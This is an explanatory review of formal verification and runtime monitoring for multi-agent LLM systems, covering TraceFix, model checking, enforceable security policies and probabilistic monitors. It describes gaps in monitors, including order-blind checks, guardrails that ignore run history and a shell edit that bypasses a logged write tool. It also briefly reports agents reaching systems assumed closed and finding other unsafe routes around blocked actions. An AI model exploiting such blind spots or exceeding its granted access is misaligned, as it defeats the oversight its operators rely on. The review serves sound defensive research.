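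The smaller differences in the table should be read with caution. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared two agent set-ups that were equivalent at the point of comparison on 100 customer-service tasks. One scored ten points higher in the first round, and they tied in the second. For seven of the ten recent coordination designs they reviewed, the reported gains were smaller than the noise they measured. They found that noise varies with the model and the benchmark, so their figure does not apply directly to TraceFix. Still, the 3.2-point gap in average objectives between monitored and prompt-only is weak evidence by itself. The gaps of about 12 points in full completion and in stuck runs are more convincing.

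#### Enforcement is not verification

None of the four runtimes used a protocol that TLC had rejected, so the 3,456 runs cannot show whether checking the protocol with TLC made any difference. The monitored and prompt-only agents both received instructions from the verified protocol, so the difference between them measures the monitor's effect. The chat-only runtime lacks the protocol, the locks and the channels, so its poor results do not show which of them matters.

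The same problem affects a prominent claim about weaker models. When Xia and colleagues switched to gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 points in the monitored and mediator runtimes and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. They attribute the smaller fall to the verified protocol, but enforcement is the better explanation because the prompt-only agents had that protocol too. The monitor also rejected more requests with the weaker model, 2,350 across 432 runs, up from 1,354.

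### What checking the protocol added

Xia and colleagues isolated the protocol's effect in a separate experiment. For 15 tasks, they ran one version of the protocol that had passed TLC and one that had failed, both in the monitored runtime.

| | Failed TLC | Passed TLC |
|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | 31.1% | 14.1% |
| Average share of objectives met | 72.6% | 82.1% |

Each version had 135 runs, for a total of 270, so the percentages in the first row correspond to 42 and 19 stuck runs. The difference was larger with one or two injected failures than with none. This makes sense because a failed tool call triggers the retries and revisions that the rejected protocols handled badly.

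Repairs never change the topology, so the monitor enforced the same rules for both versions. The improvement must have come from better instructions in the prompts.

Independent work supports the idea that instructions can have this effect. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five LLM agents play the dining philosophers, all acting at the same moment. They counted a run as deadlocked if every fork was taken and nobody could eat, or if time ran out. Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90 per cent of runs with an ordinary prompt, but in none of 20 runs when the prompt told some philosophers to take the right fork first and the others the left. Three rounds of discussion before each move also brought the rate to zero, while one round hardly helped. Of the models tested, GPT-5.2 had the lowest deadlock rate with the ordinary prompt, at 25 per cent, which was not clearly different from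 the 13 per cent for agents that moved at random. *DPBench* involves no model checking, and its ordering rule has been in textbooks for decades, whereas TLC becomes useful when no textbook rule fits the task.

The 15-task result is the most important one in the TraceFix paper, but there are three reasons not to read too much into it.

First, the effective sample is smaller than 270 because each version of a task accounts for nine runs with the same protocol. As few as three tasks could therefore produce the whole difference of 23 stuck runs. Xia and colleagues report clear gains on tasks whose first draft had deadlocked and mixed results on those where TLC had timed out.

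Second, the experiment compares repaired protocols with rejected ones, but TLC rejected the first draft in only 37.5 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. If checking reduces stuck runs by 17 points in those tasks and changes nothing in the rest, the average reduction across all 48 tasks is about six points. The monitor reduced stuck runs by about 12 points across the same tasks. This rough comparison suggests that enforcement contributed more than verification.

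Third, the experiment does not show that the traces were necessary. Claude had at least one more attempt at the repaired protocol, and asking it to review its own draft without TLC might have produced some of the same gain. A third group of protocols, revised without traces, would have tested this.

Xia and colleagues' case study is also less clear-cut than the averages. In this software task, two agents could each hold a lock the other needed. With two injected failures, the rejected protocol met 70.8 per cent of its objectives and the repaired one met them all. The repair evidently helped, but neither version deadlocked in any of its nine runs, even though TLC had found a deadlock in the rejected one.

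### What the checks leave open

#### Simplified models

When TLC ran out of time, the repair allowed fewer waiting messages or simplified how the model handles retries. The running agents kept the full retry behaviour, so TLC had not checked everything they could do. Xia and colleagues call this mismatch *semantic drift* and say it may explain the mixed results on those tasks.

TraceFix also tested whether its limit of three waiting messages per channel had hidden any errors, by rechecking five hard tasks with limits of five and seven. Four passed at every limit. These passes add no new evidence, because TraceFix treats the limit as an invariant. A pass at three already shows that no channel ever holds a fourth message, so a higher limit gives TLC no new states to explore.

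The check of the fifth task, a factory with seven agents, timed out after five minutes at all three limits. Yet Xia and colleagues report that all 48 protocols passed in under a minute, so the successful check of this one presumably used a limit below three. They say the five tasks have the most channels, but the task with the most, 24, was not among them.

#### Steps in the wrong order

The monitor checks which channels and locks each agent may use, but not when it may use them. In the software task, the repaired prompt no longer includes the instruction for the developer to take the build server's lock while holding the repository. If the topology lists that lock for the developer, the monitor will still grant it while the developer holds the repository. Xia and colleagues report that 8.8 per cent of monitored runs got stuck, which they attribute to steps taken out of order. They propose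 that the monitor keep a program counter for each agent, like `pc` in a TLA+ translation, but they have not tested this.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces the order of steps for a single agent. At each turn, the program offers the LLM only the tools allowed in the current state. In the test, the airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking, but the simulated customers refuse to say "yes" the first time and tell the agent to just get on with it.

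| LLM | Runs with an unconfirmed change, ordinary agent | With enforced order | Tasks passed, ordinary agent | With enforced order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29 of 128 | 0 | 112 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 of 50 | 0 | 20 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The zeros follow from the design, since the program withholds the booking tools until a message contains "yes" or a similar word. Enforcement had no statistically significant effect on how many tasks the agents passed. When the Haiku agent with enforcement failed a task that the ordinary one passed, it had usually given up and transferred the customer to a person. Sikaroudi then added instructions for handling a refusal before testing GPT-4.1. The TraceFix mediator may also have needed a way for agents to continue when they could not do what they had planned.

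#### Unfamiliar tasks and larger models

Xia and colleagues designed both the system and the benchmark, and they chose tasks where coordination is the main difficulty. One LLM designed all the protocols, and two small models carried out the protocols in simulation. More capable models might follow the protocol more closely or coordinate well enough without it. The paper won a best paper award at the ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems, but no independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026.

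Xia and colleagues also compare the monitored agents with a single agent that does all the work in sequence. The single agent took 304 seconds per run instead of 93 and cost 10 cents instead of 19. They do not report how many objectives the single agent met, and a team would need that figure to decide whether to use several agents or one.

### Other ways to avoid deadlock

TraceFix is unusual because it checks how several agents' steps interleave. Dantas and colleagues found that the two studies of multi-agent verification in their review both reduced the system to a single thread.

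One alternative is to write protocols in a language that makes deadlock impossible. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes one such language, ZipperGen. The designer, or an LLM, writes one program for the whole group, and a translator derives a separate program for each agent. At every loop and branch, one agent decides what happens next, and the translator adds messages to inform the other agents involved. If the survey's revision loop were written this way, the data analyst would learn whether another round was coming and would not leave early.

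Bollig and colleagues proved that the derived programs cannot deadlock and checked the proofs with the tool Lean. The result has no bounds and needs no search or repair. However, the language has only messages, local actions, branches and loops, and lacks the locks for shared resources that many of the TraceFix tasks depend on.

Other systems act while the agents are running. *SyncPlan* (2026) keeps a graph of which agent is waiting for which. Before agent A starts to wait for B, the program checks whether this would complete a cycle because B is already waiting for A, directly or through others. This test would catch two agents that wait for each other, but not the survey's deadlock, where the chain of waiting agents ends at one that has finished. *SyncPlan* leaves such cases to other parts of the system. *XFlow* (2026) compiles a written protocol into a program that controls which tools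 agents may call and records each change of state.

### What share of agent failures could these checks reach?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the most widely used classification of failures in multi-agent systems. MAST divides failures into 14 kinds, based on runs of seven agent frameworks with models that are now old. Its latest version groups them into three categories: system design (44.2 per cent), misalignment between agents (32.3 per cent) and checking of the finished work (23.5 per cent).

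Xia and colleagues cite MAST as evidence that gaps in specification and orchestration are the main cause of failure, and say that their four properties target these gaps directly. Only a few of the 14 kinds fit that description:

| Kind of failure | Share | Could TraceFix's checks find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The work ends too early | 6.2% | Yes, if the early exit leaves an agent waiting or a message unread |
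| An agent doesn't know when to stop | 12.4% | Only in part, because an endless loop violates liveness |
| An agent needlessly repeats steps | 15.7% | Only in part, for the same reason |

Even on a generous count, these make up about a third of the failures, and the clearest match accounts for only 6 per cent. Most of the other failures concern content, such as an agent ignoring the task's requirements or approving a wrong answer. A protocol can require a review before publication, but it can't ensure that the review catches such errors.

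MAST may also understate the problems that TraceFix addresses, because none of its 14 kinds of failure is a race or a deadlock. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems behind MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace, and that some of its failures, including repeated steps, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Independent agents may therefore have a different mix of failures, and MAST cannot show how often they deadlock.

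Xia and colleagues recommend their method only where agents cannot avoid sharing resources. Programmers can give each coding agent its own copy of the files and merge the results later, which removes the need for most locks. Agents in a laboratory with one mass spectrometer have to share it, so they need a protocol for taking turns.

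## When do results about the model hold for the running agents?

A safety result about a model holds for the running agents if everything they can do is also possible in the model. The argument has four steps:

1. The real system starts in a state that matches one of the model's initial states.
2. Whenever the real system takes a step, the model allows a matching step or stutters.
3. Step by step, the whole real run therefore matches a behaviour of the model.
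4. No behaviour of the model violates the safety property, so the real run does not violate it.

Matching states have to agree on everything the property mentions, such as the count. The argument holds whether the LLM chooses an agent's steps well, badly or on an attacker's instructions, as long as the model allows those steps.

This is a question of refinement, with the real system in place of the more detailed specification. Hillel Wayne's *Specification Refinement* describes refinement as a game in which every move in the detailed system needs an equivalent move in the simpler one. The two can make their choices at different times. For example, the model might have an agent choose ten tool calls before making the first, while the real agent chooses each call as it goes. Both can produce the same calls, but the real agent's state does not yet contain the later ones, so nothing in it corresponds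 to the model's list. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, solve this with a *prophecy variable*, which records a future choice in advance. They prove that if the specifications are properly written and the safety claim is true, adding variables of this kind always allows a mapping between the specifications' states.

For ordinary programs, Clarke, Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, construct the abstract model from the program itself. An agent's possible actions also depend on what its tools and passwords let it reach, which the program's text does not list. Engineers mostly write models of agents by hand, so they have to check the premises themselves.

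### Does the model allow every real action?

In the repaired design for the two agents, an agent can write only if the count still equals the number it read. Suppose the count is in an ordinary file and agent B also has a command line for running tests. B can then edit the file directly, which the model has to include as another action:

```
ShellWrite == /\ pc["B"] = "write"
              /\ x' = local["B"] + 1
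              /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT !["B"] = "done"]
              /\ UNCHANGED local
```

With `ShellWrite` added to `Next`, the five-state violation returns:

| State | How it arises | x | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 0 | read, 0 | read, 0 |
| 2 | A reads | 0 | write, 0 | read, 0 |
| 3 | B reads | 0 | write, 0 | write, 0 |
| 4 | A compares and writes | 1 | done, 0 | write, 0 |
| 5 | B writes without comparing | 1 | done, 0 | done, 0 |

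The compare-and-swap tool still works, and the earlier pass was correct for the earlier model. But that model no longer describes the agents.

Trace validation might not reveal the problem, because B's edit never appears in the log if only the official write tool produces log entries. The engineer has to consider what each tool could do, including tools unrelated to the count. In 2026, AI developers reported agents reaching systems or channels that the developers had assumed were closed, so a list of approved tools is weak evidence that a model covers every action.

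### Do the steps, limits and starting state match?

Even if a model includes every action, its results may not hold for the running agents if it combines steps that are separate in the code, such as comparing and writing.

Khan relies on a lock to make steps indivisible in the programs he studies, which share state. He says his proofs do not cover *weak memory*, where a processor may let one thread see another's writes in an unexpected order, or *lock poisoning*, where a thread crashes while holding a lock and later attempts to take it return an error. He also says that his model does not directly mirror any single deployed framework. Before applying his results to a LangGraph program, somebody would have to show which of the program's operations correspond to the model's read, generation and write phases.

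Results about the model also depend on the running system staying within the model's limits. If the model allows three waiting messages and a real queue receives a fourth, the model no longer describes that run. The program can prevent this by refusing the fourth message, but then the model needs an action for the refusal, because the sender will do something after it.

The model's starting state can also be wrong. `Init` may define every lock as free, when in fact a lock can still be held after agents crash and restart.

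### Why liveness and secrecy are harder

The transfer argument uses only `Init` and `Next`. A liveness result usually also depends on a fairness condition, so the real agents have to satisfy that condition too. For example, an LLM reviewer that raises the same objection to every draft violates strong fairness on approval.

Even weak fairness can fail while an agent is busy. Suppose the writer keeps searching the web and never submits a draft. If the model leaves out searches, each one is a stuttering step, so the model stays at "writing" forever with `Submit` enabled. Testing cannot settle whether the assumption holds, because the writer might still submit after any finite number of searches. Abadi and Lamport's result does not help, because they could not say whether a similar result holds for arbitrary liveness properties.

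Like the limit on rejections, ending the writer's turn after 20 searches makes the assumption about the LLM unnecessary, as long as each search returns or times out.

A secrecy result about the model can fail for the running agents even when the model allows everything they do. Schneider points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a set of runs can satisfy a secrecy policy while a subset violates it. Suppose the model lets the LLM write either of two public summaries, whatever a customer's private record contains. A reader of the summary then learns nothing about the record. If the real LLM always writes the first summary for customers in debt and the second for everyone else, it does only what the model allows, but the summary reveals who is in debt.

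A claim that something is possible, such as "the user can still cancel", has a similar problem. The model may contain a path to cancellation that the real program lacks.

### What can a runtime monitor enforce?

A monitor in the program around the agents can enforce an assumption about them, so the assumption no longer depends on how they behave. In the command-line example, the operating system can give write access to the file only to a small program that compares and writes in one step. B's direct edit then fails, and the engineer can remove `ShellWrite` from the model.

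Schneider studied monitors that watch a system's steps and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can use only the current run's steps so far, and it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains many of the exceptions by distinguishing steps a monitor can block from steps it can only observe. A clock tick is the standard example of the second kind.

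| Requirement | Can this kind of monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No message leaves after the agent has read a private file | Yes | The monitor remembers the read and blocks the message |
| No login for three minutes after a failed login | Yes | It observes the failure and the clock, and blocks the login |
| Every request gets an answer within three minutes | No | It cannot stop the clock |
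| The reviewer eventually approves | No | No finite run violates the requirement |
| The summary reveals nothing about the private record | No | One run cannot show a violation |

The three-minute deadline is a safety property, but the monitor has no good time to intervene, because the answer may still arrive until the deadline passes, and by then the violation has already happened. A more powerful monitor that can insert steps could send a "timed out" reply itself, if that counts as an answer under the requirement.

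To enforce the rule about private files, a monitor must keep track of earlier steps in the run. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), common rule-based guardrails check the pending tool call without using the history of the run. Reading a file and sending a message may each be acceptable alone, so such a guardrail has no basis for blocking the combination. TraceFix's monitor had a related gap because it did not check the order of steps.

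A monitor that blocks every step enforces every safety property, but it also stops the agents from doing anything useful. Basin and colleagues therefore also require that a monitor never stop a run that satisfies the property.

### When frequency matters

If a reviewer may either approve or reject, TLC can show that ten rejections in a row are possible, but not how likely they are. In *probabilistic model checking*, the engineer assigns a probability to each possible next state, and a checker such as PRISM or Storm calculates the chance that a property holds.

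Suppose the reviewer approves each draft with probability 0.3, independently of earlier rounds. The chance of rejection is 0.7 each time, so the chance of ten rejections in a row is

0.7^10 ≈ 0.028

About 2.8 per cent of drafts remain unapproved after ten rounds. A team could use this figure to decide when to pass a draft to a person.

The calculation depends heavily on the rounds being independent. Suppose half of all drafts have a 60 per cent chance of approval in each round, and the reviewer will never approve the other half. The first-round approval rate is still 30 per cent, but just over half of the drafts remain unapproved after ten rounds. A team that measured only the first round could not distinguish this case from one in which every draft has a 30 per cent chance in each round.

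In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate upper bounds on the chance of breaking a security policy that hold however uncertain events, such as the failure of a personal-information detector, are correlated. They report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. For the reviewer, a bound of this kind would be 70 per cent, since in the worst case every draft that fails the first round also fails the other nine. Without the assumption of independence, the guaranteed figure can be far higher than the likely one.

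### Learning the probabilities from past runs

Nobody knows in advance how often an LLM will make each choice, so some researchers estimate the probabilities from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this to predict unsafe behaviour. The system first appeared as *Pro2Guard* (2025).

The designer first chooses a few true-or-false conditions, which for a household robot could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of true and false values is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another in past runs and builds a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases (16.85 per cent) it turned the stove on next.

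A step that never occurred in the recorded runs would get probability zero, which could make an unsafe state look unreachable. ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every step the designer considers possible:

probability = (times this step occurred + 1) / (visits to the state + number of possible steps)

With 184 visits and four possible steps, a step nobody has seen gets a probability of about 0.5 per cent. A step the designer ruled out still gets zero, so this model can also leave out an unexpected action.

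PRISM calculates the chance of staying safe from each state. If that chance falls below a chosen threshold while the agent is running, the monitor stops it or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini:

| Response and threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
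| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs at random would reduce unsafe behaviour and task completion by the same proportion. At a threshold of 0.5, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 47 per cent and task completion by 31 per cent, so its predictions were useful but far from precise. Warnings worked much better, reducing unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent and task completion by 20 per cent. But Wang and colleagues do not compare the warnings with a fixed safety reminder in the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the predictions.

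In another test, ProbGuard monitored a driving simulator whose software does not use an LLM. It warned of every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. The longest warning came at a threshold of 0.7, where ProbGuard also raised false alarms in all the safe scenarios. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

These results have no statistical guarantee, because Wang and colleagues used only 30 runs for each model. They calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving models, and 530 to about 100,000 for the household ones, to have a 95 per cent chance that the estimated probability is within ten percentage points of the true one. Any such guarantee also assumes that the chosen states capture everything that affects what happens next, which is doubtful for an LLM that responds to its whole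 conversation.

ProbGuard does not update its model while the agent runs, so its probabilities can become outdated if a new LLM, a new prompt or an attacker changes the agent's behavior. ProbGuard's warnings can also change that behavior, and the recorded runs do not show how the agent reacts to them.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a system that models a running agent as a *Markov decision process*, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result. The system updates the model's probabilities after each observed step, and the model checker Storm periodically recalculates figures such as the chance of success. Koohestani connected the system to RepairAgent, an LLM agent that fixes software bugs, to show that the design works, but reports no measurements of whether it made the agent safer or more reliable.

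Continuous learning does not fully solve the problem of changing behaviour. If a tool succeeds in 900 of its first 1,000 calls and then starts failing half the time, its overall success rate is still about 86 per cent after 100 more calls. Giving recent calls more weight would make the estimate react faster, but it would then rest on less data. Also, the reported chance of success is the highest that any way of choosing actions could achieve, so it can stay high while the agent keeps choosing badly.

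### How much is it worth to verify the surrounding program?

Xia and colleagues argue that when agents run at the same time and change shared data, failures often come more from poor coordination than from the limited ability of any one agent. On this view, verifying the program around the LLM is valuable because it rules out whole classes of failure. If the premises hold, lost updates cannot happen with the current LLM or its replacement, even those that would require a rare ordering of steps.

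Others think the serious risks lie in what the model leaves out. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) says that runtime monitoring is a necessary layer of validation but cannot replace the other evidence around it, and finds that most monitoring papers cover only local safeguards. Dantas and colleagues conclude that no system yet gives formal safety guarantees for whole tasks. They cite a study of tool-using agents in which monitors blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues say this single study needs independent replication.

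The two views differ mainly over whether the worst failures have to pass through a step that the program can detect and block. If every outgoing message goes through the monitor, the program can block an agent from sending a private file, but a properly reviewed report can still give the wrong dose for a patient even though every step followed the protocol. The case for verification is therefore strongest for agents with a few narrow tools and weakest for agents with a command line and open internet access, where nobody can be confident of having listed every action.
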